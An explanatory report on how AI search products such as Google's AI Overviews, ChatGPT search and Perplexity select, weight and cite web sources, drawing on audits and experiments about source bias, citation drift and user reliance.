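# Bias and Trust in AI Search: How Combined Answers Select Sources and Whether Users Rely on Them Appropriately

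## What AI search products do, and the argument that they mislead

An AI search product searches the web and returns an answer written by a language model, a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to write. The answer usually links to some of the pages it draws on. Google's AI Overviews, ChatGPT with search, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity all work this way. Conventional search returns a ranked list of links, and the user decides which to read.

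Google's guidance for website owners uses the example of a user asking how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds. A conventional results page might show a garden centre's guide to weedkillers, a university's advice on mowing height, a video, and a forum thread in which two gardeners disagree about digging up the whole lawn. The user reads the titles, opens one or two results, may notice that the garden centre sells the weedkiller it recommends, and puts together an answer. An AI search product puts together an answer before the user opens any results. It might tell the user, in three sentences with a few links beside them, to treat the weeds with a selective herbicide in spring, mow high, and reseed the bare patches in autumn. If the answer leaves out the gardeners' disagreement, a user who reads only the answer can't know that it existed.

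*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes a change from navigation, in which people choose from a list of sources, to synthesis, in which they read a single answer. Synthesis is useful when no single page answers a question well, because a few sentences drawn from several pages can save a lot of reading.

### The main products and how they work

AI Overviews reaches far more people than the others because Google places it at or near the top of its ordinary results page, where people see it without asking for it. Google first offered the feature as an opt-in experiment in May 2023 and launched it to US users under its present name a year later (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Overviews*). By June 2026 it had more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to a Google figure in EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*. Google also runs AI Mode,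 a conversational version of search, which accounted for 6.8% of the searches that the analytics firm Similarweb tracked in October 2026 (Goodwin, 2026, *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*). Haynes (2026) reports in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* that AI Overviews, AI Mode and traditional search are becoming one product.

ChatGPT is the most popular chatbot. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which 44% of US adults said they used it, and about four in ten said they used chatbots to look for information. Much of that use is not AI search in the sense meant here, because a chatbot that answers from its training alone has no web pages to choose between. Shopifreaks' *Google's AI Overviews now appear in 43% of searches* (2026) relays a Similarweb estimate that only 6.8% of US ChatGPT desktop queries produced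 an answer with citations by May 2026.

AI search usually works by retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Google's ranking systems pull these documents from its search index. Retrieval gives the model specific material to write from, including information newer than its training data, but does not guarantee that every sentence in the answer matches that material. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites earlier research in which models still made unsupported statements when given the documents.

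The system can also search for more than the user typed. It turns the question into several searches, known as sub-queries, a practice Google calls query fan-out. For the weedy lawn, Google gives three possible sub-queries, which cover the best herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals, and preventing weeds. If the second were replaced with another search about herbicides, the model would probably have a different set of pages to write from, even though the user's question had not changed.

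A citation is a link that the product shows as a source alongside its answer. The system may have read many pages it does not cite. Xu and colleagues counted a median of eight citations per AI Overview in spring 2026, with a range of one to 32. Users might not see all of them. In April 2025, Google's desktop results page highlighted at most three citations until the user clicked for more, and a phone might show none (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*).

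### How often people meet a combined answer

Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports that 65% of US adults surveyed in August 2025 said they came across these summaries at least sometimes. Six months later, 60% of respondents to a survey by Gottfried and colleagues said they read them. Both surveys depend on people recognizing AI summaries, and at least a tenth of respondents in each were not sure. Audits avoid this problem because researchers send many queries to a product from outside and record what it returns.

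Aral and colleagues ran the largest such audit. They sent the same 11,372 queries to Google in autumn 2024 and late summer 2025, and in the United States the share that produced an AI Overview rose from 42% to 67%. Because the queries were the same, the rise reflects changes at Google rather than new habits among users. The rise was steepest for queries about Covid, from 1% to 66%. Aral and colleagues connect this to the change of US administration and its reversal of policy on Covid misinformation, but that is a guess about motive. The audit included only 74 Covid queries, sampled twice, most of a year apart, so it provides little evidence about when or why Google changed course. It does show that a company can greatly alter what people see on a sensitive subject without announcing it.

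Xu and colleagues found a far lower rate than 67% in more recent data, with only 13.7% of queries producing an AI Overview. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they collected the 55,393 queries that Google listed as trending in the US and ran each in a fresh browser. The difference between the two figures might suggest that Google cut the feature back sharply over the winter.

Differences between the query sets explain a good part of the gap. About two thirds of the queries in the Aral set were questions. In the trending set, fewer than 8% were questions, and half the queries concerned sport. Xu and colleagues found overviews on 64.7% of questions and 9.5% of other queries. If their queries had contained the same proportion of questions as the Aral set, those two rates would give an overall figure of about 46%. The calculation is rough, because one team used a language model to label the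 questions and the other used the first word of the query, but the adjustment still removes more than half the difference between the two studies. Differences in topic may account for some of the rest, since trending queries follow the day's matches and news.

Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) report an even higher figure in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*. In June and July 2026, they searched from Milan using queries that people had typed into Bing, nearly two thirds of them on general knowledge. Google returned an overview for 97% of the 499 English queries. Aral and colleagues had drawn about 3,400 of their queries from the same Bing collection, so Google may well have expanded the feature again between the two audits. But Li, Guan and colleagues also searched from another country and with a logged-in account, so the comparison cannot show which of these factors explain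 the higher figure.

None of these sets matches what an ordinary person types in a month. Chapekis and colleagues came closer with browsing records from 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. About 18% of the panel's Google searches in March 2025 led to a page with an AI Overview. (The researchers loaded the results pages themselves in April, so a few panelists may have seen something different.) Later industry estimates are higher but vary widely. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reports July 2026 estimates of 43% from the analytics firm Similarweb and 48% from its competitor Semrush, compared with industry estimates of 13% to 20% a year earlier. A study by the research firm SparkToro, covered in Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand*, found AI summaries on just over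 20% of searches between January and April 2026.

So no single exposure rate applies to everyone. Someone who mostly types the names of teams and websites will see few combined answers, while someone who asks Google full questions will see them most of the time. Xu and colleagues suspect that people who ask full questions tend to know less about the subject and depend more on the answer, but they did not test this.

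### The argument in four premises

Critics of AI search make several complaints that are easy to run together. Set out in order, they form an argument with four premises:

1. The system's choice and weighting of sources is skewed.
2. The answer contains statements that its sources do not support.
3. The product presents the answer with more authority than the answer has earned.
4. Users rely on the answer without noticing when it is wrong.

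Critics conclude from these four complaints that people come away from AI search with a skewed picture of the subject and more confidence in it than the answer justifies. Aral and colleagues make all four complaints. They accept that every information system is sometimes wrong, but they worry about one that is "persuasively, confidently, and selectively wrong".

The best-known failure of AI Overviews came from a poor source. Days after the US launch in May 2024, an overview suggested using glue to keep the cheese on a pizza, advice that Rijo traces to an old forum post. Liz Reid, then head of Google Search, blamed errors of this kind on misread queries, missed nuance and a lack of good web material on some subjects, and denied that the model had made things up. If she is right, the model did not invent the advice, but the problem of source selection remains. One absurd answer does not establish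 a skew, meaning a systematic lean. Finding a skew takes a large number of queries and a stated standard against which to compare the sources.

Unsupported statements are a separate fault that can occur even with excellent sources. Aral and colleagues repeat a case found by researchers at the University of Washington, in which Google's AI result stated that women who had an abortion were four times more likely to develop an infection. The study it referred to had found the higher risk in women who decided against an abortion, so a better choice of source would not have prevented the error.

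The complaint about authority concerns how combined answers are presented. They are written in a single voice and usually appear above every other result, and some readers may not realise that a machine wrote them. Advice to spray the lawn carries more weight when it appears as the answer than when it comes from a garden centre that sells herbicide.

In a Pew Research Center survey, only 6% of the Americans who had seen AI summaries said they trusted the information a lot, and 46% said they had little or no trust in it. These answers seem to count against the fourth premise, but they do not settle it, because the survey measured stated trust rather than reliance. Someone with a low opinion of AI summaries in general can still act on the one they just read.

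The argument also requires that an answer be faulty and that the user miss the fault. Relying on well-sourced, fully supported answers would do little harm, and users who checked everything would lose only a few minutes to a bad one. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong and users accept nine in ten. Nobody is misled if the answers they reject are exactly the wrong ones, but if they reject at random, 9% of all answers are both wrong and believed. Average error and average trust are the same in both cases, so these averages cannot show whether users are misled. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) gives a reason to fear the worse case. It found that bias in the choice of sources grew when the model turned them into an answer, and that users had little means of seeing this because varied links can suggest a breadth that the text lacks.

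### The counter-claim: conventional search has the same faults

The main objection to the argument is that conventional search is also biased and that people also trust it too readily. Google chooses the order of its results, and a user who opens only the top one gets a single source's view of the lawn, which may be a garden centre's. An answer built from eight pages could well be broader. As Chapekis and colleagues point out, Google has also shown summaries and extracts alongside its links for over a decade, and earlier research found that such features reduced clicks and influenced which sources people found credible.

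Their browsing data also cast doubt on the idea that users once compared sources carefully and have now stopped. On results pages without an AI Overview, panelists clicked a search result in only 15% of visits. In some of the other visits, panelists went on to refine their query, and in others the page already displayed the fact they needed. Even so, many conventional searches evidently ended without the user opening a source.

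The two large audits reached opposite conclusions about source quality. Aral and colleagues found that the sources in AI Overviews were worse than those in the conventional results, while Xu and colleagues found that they were better on most of their measures.

The objection accepts the four premises as descriptions of AI search but disputes the inference that AI search leaves people worse informed than they would otherwise have been. Defenders of the argument can reply that a list at least keeps rival sources and their names in view, so readers can compare them, whereas a combined answer has already selected what to include. Whether that difference matters depends on how many readers ever compared sources in a list. An error rate for AI answers cannot settle this on its own. Researchers would need to have similar people look up the same questions with each kind of search, then measure what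 they end up believing.

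## How an AI search product chooses its sources

Before showing an answer about the weedy lawn, an AI search product has to decide whether to answer, turn the question into searches, retrieve and rank pages, pass text from them to the model, and pick a few to cite. A page can drop out at any of these steps, and the user sees only the ones left at the end, so a skew in the citations could have begun at any step.

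Google describes the process mainly in *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, a document for website owners. Schwartz (2026) reproduces much of it in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. The document lists the steps but gives no figures. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) has the most detailed figures. Chen and Koudas questioned the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity every day from 24 June to 21 September 2026, and collected 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations. Most of the questions (651) were about home internet service in the United States, a market with a few large brands. Another 55 were about proposal-writing software for architecture, engineering and construction firms, a market of small, little-known vendors.

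An answer shows its citations but not the search behind it, so Chen and Koudas replayed the questions through the companies' APIs, the interfaces programmers use to access a model directly, and recorded what the APIs returned besides the answer. ChatGPT's API returned the sub-queries and a ranked list of the pages they found. Gemini's returned the sub-queries and the sources used, without a ranking. There was no replay for Perplexity, so the results on ranking apply only to ChatGPT. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below come from the home internet questions.

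### Whether to answer, and whether to search

Google's *AI features and your website* said that overviews appear only when its systems determine that they are "additive" to conventional search. Its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, refers to cases where generative AI "can be especially helpful". Outsiders can record which queries get an overview but can't see why the others don't.

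A chatbot can also choose not to search, which excludes every web page as a source. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, sent 380 requests to each of three models with search switched on. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini searched for 50.3% of them. Its answers without a search averaged more than 1,300 characters, so they were not refusals or one-line replies. Gemini 3.5 Flash returned evidence of a search for 88.2% of requests, and Perplexity's Sonar, which cannot skip the search, retrieved pages every time.

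Older models behaved similarly. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* examined about 14,000 conversations from LMArena, a website where people compare models, and found that Gemini gave 34% of its answers, and GPT-4o 24%, without explicitly fetching any web pages.

Users can often recognise an answer written without a search because it has no links. When ChatGPT's model did not search in the replay, 83.1% of the answers Chen and Koudas had earlier collected to the same question cited no sources, compared with 7.1% when it did search.

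### Writing the sub-queries

Once the system decides to search, it seldom searches for what the user typed. ChatGPT's model split each question into about four keyword queries and kept 43% of the user's words. It added the current year to 23% of these queries and a brand the user had not mentioned to 28%. A question about a weedy lawn might become a search for the best weedkiller of 2026, perhaps with a manufacturer's name, which would return mostly pages about weedkiller. Gemini's model wrote about three sub-questions in ordinary language and stayed closer to the original, adding a year to 2% and a brand to 5%.

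Both models wrote new sub-queries for every answer. When ChatGPT's model answered the same question twice on the same day, only 2.7% of the distinct sub-queries from the two runs appeared in both. The overlap in cited pages, measured the same way, was 15%. Two answers that cite three pages each and share one have an overlap of 20%, so an average of 15% means that two people who ask ChatGPT's model the same question on the same day will often have no cited page in common.

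Rewriting a question can also lose relevant pages. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), six openly available models wrote sub-queries for 809 questions whose relevant pages were already known. For all six, the original question found more of those pages than the sub-queries, by 6.9 to 12.8 percentage points. The gap was smallest for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose sub-queries found 77.8% of the pages, against 84.7% for the original question. Even that model's sub-queries did worse than the original on a third of the questions and better on only 12%.

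Those models wrote all their sub-queries at once. In another of the paper's tests, a search agent that worked in sequence found 50.4% of the right pages, against 37.1% for a direct search that returned the same number of pages. Google says an AI Overview starts with the ranked results for the user's query and adds results from sub-queries to them. A badly chosen sub-query would then add less useful pages without removing the better ones, unless the model has no room for them all.

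Most users never see the sub-queries, but a technically skilled outsider sometimes can. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) used the data that the ChatGPT website sends during an answer to recover ChatGPT's searches, the candidate pages and the references ChatGPT selected. No comparable record of AI Overviews is public.

### Retrieving and ranking the pages

Before a page can rank, it must be in Google's search index and eligible to appear in search results with a text extract. The website must also be included in the generative AI features through Search Console, Google's tool for site owners. If the university with the mowing advice is not included, its page cannot appear in an overview, and the user cannot tell that it is missing.

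Blocking a company's crawler, the program that collects pages, does not always stop the company's AI search product from citing a page. Chen and Koudas found that 7.1% of the pages ChatGPT cited had instructions telling OpenAI's search crawler to stay away, and 19.9% of the pages Gemini cited had such instructions for Google's. They read the instructions when they downloaded the pages, so some sites may have added them after the companies had already collected the text.

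In the replay, 97% of the pages that ChatGPT's search retrieved were absent from Google's top 50 for the same sub-queries, and 99% were absent from Bing's top 30. About half of the retrieved pages came from websites that appeared in Google's top 50, so the two systems often chose different pages from the same sites. An earlier paper by Chen, Wang and colleagues, *Navigating the Shift*, found a similar gap with larger models. It compared the websites that four AI systems cited with those in Google's top ten for 1,000 ranking requests, such as one for the most reliable smartphones. The average overlap ranged from 4.0% for GPT-4o to 15.2% for Perplexity's Sonar Pro.

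Little is known about how ChatGPT's search ranks pages. Chen and Koudas found that a page's rank correlated weakly with how close its meaning was to the sub-query (0.20), and even more weakly with the words they shared (0.08). A page on getting rid of dandelions could therefore rank well in a search about lawn weeds, even with few words in common. They conclude that the ranking depends on signals they could not observe.

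#### Does it matter what is on the page?

An industry now advises publishers on how to earn citations from AI search, typically by adding blocks of frequently asked questions, summary boxes and author details. Such advice is hard to test because popular websites use these devices more and also get cited more for other reasons. Chen and Koudas dealt with this by comparing each page only with other pages of the same website. In simplified form, their model is

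log₂(1 + citations of the page) = level of its website + effects of the page's features + remainder

The method gives each website its own baseline, so a site's popularity isn't attributed to features that its pages happen to share. It can't remove other differences between pages on the same site, and the results are associations.

Among pages from different websites, those with a question-and-answer block had 18.1% more citations. Among pages from the same website, those with a block had 3.4% fewer, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The apparent benefit came from differences between websites, since the blocks appeared on 43% of pages in the most-cited quarter of websites and 23% in the least-cited quarter. Pages that closely matched the questions people asked did still have more citations. Citations were 15.5% higher when a page's best-matching paragraph was one standard deviation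 closer to a question, and 14.1% higher when its title was closer by the same amount.

Even so, all the page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same website. Chen and Koudas ruled out chance as the reason by counting each page's citations separately on odd and even days, across all three products. The two counts agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.82, so some pages were consistently cited far more than other pages on the same website.

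Retrieval explained much more of the same variation. How often a page appeared in the replayed searches and how often it ranked in the top five together accounted for 32% (95% confidence interval 24% to 42%). When the researchers shuffled these retrieval records among pages of the same website, the figure fell to 0.05%.

The 32% and the 2.8% measure overlapping causes, since what a page says partly determines whether the search retrieves it. Retrieval was also bound to follow citation more closely, because in the replay the model never cited a page that the search had not returned. The comparison still shows that much of the selection happens in a ranking that publishers and users cannot inspect. About two thirds of the variation remains unexplained, partly because the replay took place after the 90 days were over. It explained 42% of the variation in the last days' citations but only 14%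 in the first two weeks'. In the software market the gap was narrower, at 30% against 10%, and the sample was too small to rule out chance.

### From 26 pages to three

For each question, ChatGPT's search returned 26 pages on average and the answer cited three. Chen and Koudas call the 26 pages "consulted", which means that the search listed them as sources, not necessarily that the model read each one in full. In the document that Schwartz reproduces, Google says that the model receives snippets, or short extracts, from the ranked results as a basis for the overview. If the university's page has its warning about pets and herbicide in the ninth paragraph, the snippet may leave it out. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) points out that the system can also drop a page the search has found, either when it reorders the results or when it reaches the limit on how much text the model can take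 in.

ChatGPT's model was much more likely to cite pages that its own search ranked highly. It cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first, 12.2% of those ranked 6 to 10, and 3.5% of those ranked 11 to 20. Pages that came back from several searches had 10.8 times the odds of being cited.

The kind of page mattered too. At equal rank, a page on a brand's own website had 1.71 times other pages' odds of making the final selection. A comparison page had about a third of the odds it would otherwise have had, and a Reddit thread had slightly less than that. This pattern may not hold for topics such as lawn care, because many of the questions were about the prices and speeds of particular internet providers, and a provider's own site is the obvious place to look those up.

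The ratio of three to 26 is close to that in ordinary use of ChatGPT. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) analysed logs of real conversations and found that ChatGPT cited 13.3% of the pages its searches returned. Other chatbots ranged from 1.8% for Grok to 34.1% for DeepSeek, so the ratio depends on the product. In the replay, all 22,315 pages that ChatGPT's model cited were on the list its search had returned, but about 5% of ChatGPT's citations in the real conversations matched no logged search result. Either the logs are incomplete or the consumer product has another way of finding links.

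#### The order in which the model reads

The steep fall in citations by rank could mean that the search puts the best pages first, or that the model favours whatever it reads first. To separate the two, Chen and Koudas removed the search step and gave each model eight real sources for each of 100 questions, rotating the order until every source had appeared in every position. ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Position made no difference for Gemini's model. The original search ranking still predicted ChatGPT's citations after the reordering, so position explains only part of the fall.

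In *Predicting What Answer Engines Cite*, Bajemon and Rochet (2026) also held the sources fixed, but tested ten answer engines instead of two. For each of up to 229 questions, every engine received the same five sources in the same order and could not search for more. They measured the share of each answer's text that cited each source, weighting each sentence by its position in the answer. They then ranked the five sources by that share and compared the rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

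The engines agreed with one another at 0.704. The best prediction programs, which read the question and the sources but not the answer, reached about 0.58, and ranking the sources by position reached 0.131. The average citation share was 23.4% for the first source and 16.4% for the fifth, compared with 20% under an even split.

Models from different companies therefore choose fairly similar sources when given the same pages. If the same is true of live products, much of the difference between their citations must come from earlier steps, the sub-queries and the ranking. Bajemon and Rochet, who work for an AI visibility company, say that their benchmark does not establish this. Choosing among five sources also leaves less room for disagreement than choosing among 26, and four of the ten engines came from one company.

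### What the model already holds about a brand

A language model has associations from its training that can affect how it answers a question. Chen and Koudas call these its prior, and measured them by asking each model, without search, which brands and websites it would recommend for every question. ChatGPT's model included a brand in its sub-queries in 67% of cases when the brand was in its prior and in 11% of cases when it was not. Websites in the prior ranked higher in its lists and had 1.6 times the odds of being cited compared with other websites at the same rank. Of its citations, 47% went to websites it would have named without searching. Some of this overlap would occur anyway, because a few large sites are relevant to most questions about home internet. Matching the citations against the prior for a different question still gave an overlap of 25%.

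Well-known brands also have more pages and more coverage, so these figures cannot prove that the prior is the cause. An experiment by Chen and Koudas provides stronger evidence. They wrote profiles of competing products, all about the same length, and gave the models five at a time, along with a real question and an independent excerpt about each product. Some versions showed the brand names and others masked them, but the facts stayed the same. The models had to pick a top three in each answer.

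Showing the products' names changed their chances of a top-three place more than rerunning the same prompt did, by a factor of 2.1 for ChatGPT's model and 3.3 for Gemini's. With ChatGPT's model, Spectrum's chance fell by 33 percentage points when its name was shown, while Google Fiber's rose by 12. Many of the questions were about fibre connections, and Spectrum is known for cable. Showing the names of the excerpts' publishers had much less effect.

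The researchers then assigned the names to the profiles at random and told the model that the names carried no information. ChatGPT still put the same profile in its top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another.

Brands can also enter an answer without any source. In 46% of cases where ChatGPT's model mentioned a brand that the user had not, no cited page named it. Chen and colleagues had already found that 16% of the names in GPT-4o's product rankings appeared in none of the extracts it had retrieved. In rankings of SUVs, the extracts nearly always mentioned Toyota and Honda, but Cadillac and Infiniti often made the list without appearing in any extract.

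They also swapped two brand names throughout the extracts. If the model relied on the extracts, the two brands should then swap places in its ranking. The swap moved little-known brands by 4.6 places on average and famous ones by 2.6, but shuffling the order of the extracts moved them by almost as much, 4.2 and 2.3 places. Most of the movement was therefore probably instability, so the test provides limited evidence about whether the model relies on its training to rank famous brands.

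The software market gives clearer evidence that a model's prior knowledge of brands matters less where that knowledge is limited. ChatGPT's model named the tracked software vendors unprompted for only 2% to 16% of questions, against 61% to 72% for the large internet providers, and it added brands to just 3% of its sub-queries. The software vendors therefore relied more on search to get into an answer than the large providers did. Citing an independent page that named a software vendor raised the odds that the answer named that vendor by a factor of about 40, compared with about four for the internet providers.

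### How quickly the cited pages change

Although two answers on the same day have few links in common, some pages are cited repeatedly over two weeks. Chen and Koudas divided the 90 days into two-week windows and measured how much of the variation in citations between pages of the same website carried over from one window to another. Within a single window, 63% to 67% of the variation was repeatable. Two weeks later, 40% still carried over for ChatGPT, 47% for Gemini and 22% for Perplexity. After ten weeks, the figures were 14%, 29% and zero.

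The Perplexity figures rest on little data, since 96% of its answers in the study contained no citations. Because of the drift, a list of the other two products' most-cited pages goes out of date within a season, even without an announced change. A researcher has to sample a product repeatedly to learn whether it leans towards certain sources, because one day's citations may reflect only that day's searches.

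### From the API to the product people use

Chen and Koudas got all their answers from small, cheap models reached through an API, using GPT-5.4 nano for ChatGPT. The consumer products may behave differently, and *Sources of Truth* suggests that the difference can be very large for ChatGPT. On the same kind of mental health questions, the ChatGPT product cited 641 websites in English, while gpt-5.4-mini cited only 21. Google's and Perplexity's API models were much closer to their products. For example, Google's API model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cited 457 websites in English and its AI Overviews product cited 468, though they may not have cited the same pages.

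The exact percentages for ChatGPT still need checking against the product itself, but logs of real conversations already support the overall pattern of many pages retrieved and few cited. The prior has not been checked in this way, and a larger model with more detailed knowledge might rely on it more or less. The questions were also commercial, written in English for companies that use the researchers' own monitoring platform. A model that adds brand names to a search for broadband may not do anything comparable with a question about vaccines or lawn care.

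Consumer AI search products are difficult to study directly because they reveal so little. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) examined the source lists that outsiders could capture in July 2026. AI Overviews exposed only its citations. Perplexity and Gemini each had two fields, but both held the same pages, so they revealed no pages that had been read and then dropped. ChatGPT's interface gave a list of search results and a list of sources, but only five of the 604 cited pages appeared among the 1,481 search results. ChatGPT had evidently not chosen its sources from the visible results, so comparing the two lists would give a wrong answer about which pages it had rejected.

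### Google's account against the audits

In the document that Schwartz reproduces, Google says that the model writes an answer from the results it has found, then links to pages that support the answer, a step Google calls corroboration. The system finally chooses which of these links to display, balancing relevance and quality with a clear layout and diverse sources. An earlier explainer, *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search*, described overviews as showing information "backed up by top web results".

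Many of the links in AI Overviews do not come from the top of the ordinary results page. Search Engine Journal reports an analysis by Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, in which 37% of the pages cited in AI Overviews ranked in Google's top ten for the query and 36% ranked outside the top 100.

In *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined AI Overviews for "Your Money or Your Life" queries, Google's term for subjects such as health and finance where bad information can do serious harm. The overviews cited pages written by AI more often than pages written by people, even at equal rank in the search results. The difference came mainly from citations to pages outside the retrieved results, so an audit of only the ordinary results list would have missed most of it.

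Ahrefs proposes sub-queries as one possible explanation. A page that ranks nowhere for "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds" might be the top result for "remove weeds without chemicals", and Google's description would then be accurate, if easy to misread. Chen and Koudas could test this for Gemini's API model because they had its sub-queries. Only 5.6% of the pages it cited were in Google's top ten for those sub-queries, and 93% were absent from the top 50. Sub-queries alone cannot explain so little overlap. However, the much higher overlap in the Ahrefs figures for AI Overviews suggests that AI Overviews and the API model use Google's results differently.

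Corroboration may explain some of the rest. Google said in earlier guidance that its models identify more supporting pages while generating a response. The model could therefore have drafted a sentence before finding the page cited for it, in which case the link would show users where to check the statement but not where it came from. Outsiders can't identify these links because an AI Overview displays them in the same way as links to pages the model drew on.

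### What three links reveal about 26 pages

Suppose ChatGPT retrieves 26 pages about the weedy lawn and shows the user three, all recommending a herbicide in spring. The user can open those three to check whether they support the answer. If the product behaves as the API model did, the user can also infer that its search found these pages and probably ranked them fairly high.

The user cannot infer that the other 23 pages agreed. Suppose that 13 of the 26 favoured herbicide and 13 opposed it, and that the system picked three at random. All three would be on the same side 22% of the time, and the answer would then appear to show a consensus among sources that were evenly split. The real choice is not random, and the sub-queries may already have tilted the 26 pages towards herbicide.

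The links also don't show why a page is missing. The gardeners' forum thread may have been ineligible, or the sub-queries may have missed it. It may have ranked eighteenth, or the model may have received it and cited something else. If the answer names a brand of weedkiller, the name could have come from the model's training and not appear on any of the three pages. Asking the same question again would probably bring up different links, and the user would learn a little more about the pages the first answer left out.

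## How sources are weighted and worded in the combined answer

A source's weight is how much it contributes to what the answer says. The links beside an answer show which pages the product listed, but not how much weight each one had. The advice on the weedy lawn might come almost entirely from the garden centre's guide, even if the university's page is listed beside it.

### Listed but barely used

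Part of this gap is visible in two Chinese products, DeepSeek and Tencent's Yuanbao. Both list their sources and put numbered markers in the text, so readers can see which listed sources have no marker in the answer. Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, collected 57,558 citations from the two products and found no marker for 39.3% of them. This is only a rough guide to how many sources went unused, because the model may have used some of those pages without marking them.

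Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, used an indirect measure for ChatGPT, Google and Perplexity. They analysed answers to 602 prompts and scored each cited page with a formula:

influence = 0.20 × repeated references + 0.15 × early first reference + 0.20 × share of paragraphs that refer to the page + 0.25 × similarity of vocabulary + 0.20 × overlap in phrases

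Each part of the influence score runs from 0 to 1. ChatGPT cited 6.9 pages per prompt, with an average score of 0.27. Google cited 12.1 and Perplexity 16.4, and both averaged about 0.06. An answer that cites more pages has less room for each, but this explains only part of the gap, since ChatGPT's total score divided among Google's 12.1 pages would still average 0.15. Some of the remaining difference may come from how each product attaches links to its text, because the score counts references as well as shared wording.

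Encyclopedia pages also averaged higher than news pages (0.21 versus 0.07), even though the sample contained about three times as many news pages.

### What the answer takes from each page

*Answer Bubbles* compares answers with their sources by meaning instead of wording. It runs 11,000 real Google queries, 1,000 on each of 11 topics, through four systems: GPT-4o-mini with web search, the same model without it, Google's AI Overviews, and conventional Google Search. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and GPT-6. The queries are older, from a collection Google made around 2018.

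For 1,100 of the queries, the researchers broke each answer into single factual statements, about 16 per answer, and each cited page into passages of about 100 words. A program trained to judge whether one text implies another then estimated how well each page supported each statement. A page's coverage is the average of these estimates, so a page with coverage of 0.7 supports roughly 70% of what the answer says.

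The paper's first measure, equal coverage, shows how much coverage varies among the pages cited in one answer. For a query q whose answer cites K pages,

EC(q) = (1/K) × Σ |p(q,k) − p̄(q)|

where p(q,k) is the coverage of page k and p̄(q) is the average over all K pages. If three pages have coverage of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.5 and EC is (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) / 3, or 0.13. Zero means that the answer matches all its sources equally well. AI Overviews averaged 0.177 and GPT-4o-mini with search 0.164.

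The second measure, coverage parity, picks up kinds of page that do well or badly across many answers:

CP = (1/|A|) × Σ |average of p(q,k) − p̄(q) over pages of kind a|

Here A is a set of kinds, such as short, medium and long pages, and |A| is the number of kinds in it. In AI Overviews, pages under 200 words were 0.177 below the average for their answer, pages of 200 to 800 words were 0.015 above it, and longer pages were 0.046 above it. The mean of those three distances is 0.079, the highest CP in the study. The table gives differences from the average, in percentage points, for the kinds of page that stood out.

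| Kind of page | GPT-4o-mini with search | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | +2.6 | +5.4 |
| Over 800 words | +3.9 | +4.6 |
| Under 200 words | −13.4 | −17.7 |
| Government | −4.2 | −3.5 |
| Negative in tone | no clear difference | −13.8 |
| Social media and forums | almost none cited | −22.1 |

The gap is very large for social media and forums. Average coverage in AI Overviews was 44.7%, so a typical forum thread would have had about half that. Such pages made up 8.5% of AI Overviews' citations, but its answers had little in common with them.

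Coverage shows that a page agrees with an answer, not that the model took the statement from it. Wikipedia will score well on any widely known fact, whichever page the model used. The program also could match only text that the researchers managed to extract. Khan Academy, whose lessons are mostly videos, scored 31 points below average, lower than Reddit, though the sample had only 21 of its pages. Missing text may also explain part of the shortfall for forum threads and short pages, and a long guide may contain more of what the user asked for. The Wikipedia result has some independent support, since Zhang and colleagues also found heavy use of encyclopedias with a measure based largely on wording and references.

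### Which source wins when two disagree

Real pages differ in length, style and content as well as in who published them, so coverage scores can't show why a model followed one page over another. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) avoided this problem in *Whose Facts Win?* by creating 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional subjects, such as people, buildings and events. The two tables in a pair disagreed on a single fact, such as a person's nationality, and both versions were equally plausible. The researchers gave each table an invented source, which could be a government agency, a newspaper, a private person or a social media user. Thirteen open models, which anyone can download, then had to choose between the two answers.

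Their measure compares each model with itself:

source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 55% when neither table names a source. The 5 points above 50% might come from the order of the tables or from something about the fact itself. If the probability rises to 70% when table A is attributed to a government agency and table B to a social media user, the source preference is +15 points. Subtracting the original 55% leaves only the effect of naming the sources. The researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

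All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one without. Eleven favoured institutions (government and newspapers) over individuals (private people and social media users), and the combined ranking put government first and newspapers second. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

A second copy of the weaker source's table overturned this ranking. When two social media users supplied the same table and a government agency contradicted them, all 13 models switched to the social media version, with an average shift of 34 points. In the example above, that would turn a 15-point preference for the government into a 19-point preference against it. The models responded mainly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it, though a majority of sources might be a sensible reason to switch. The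 shift was still 30 points when the researchers showed one user's table twice, but only 6 points when they named both users above a single table.

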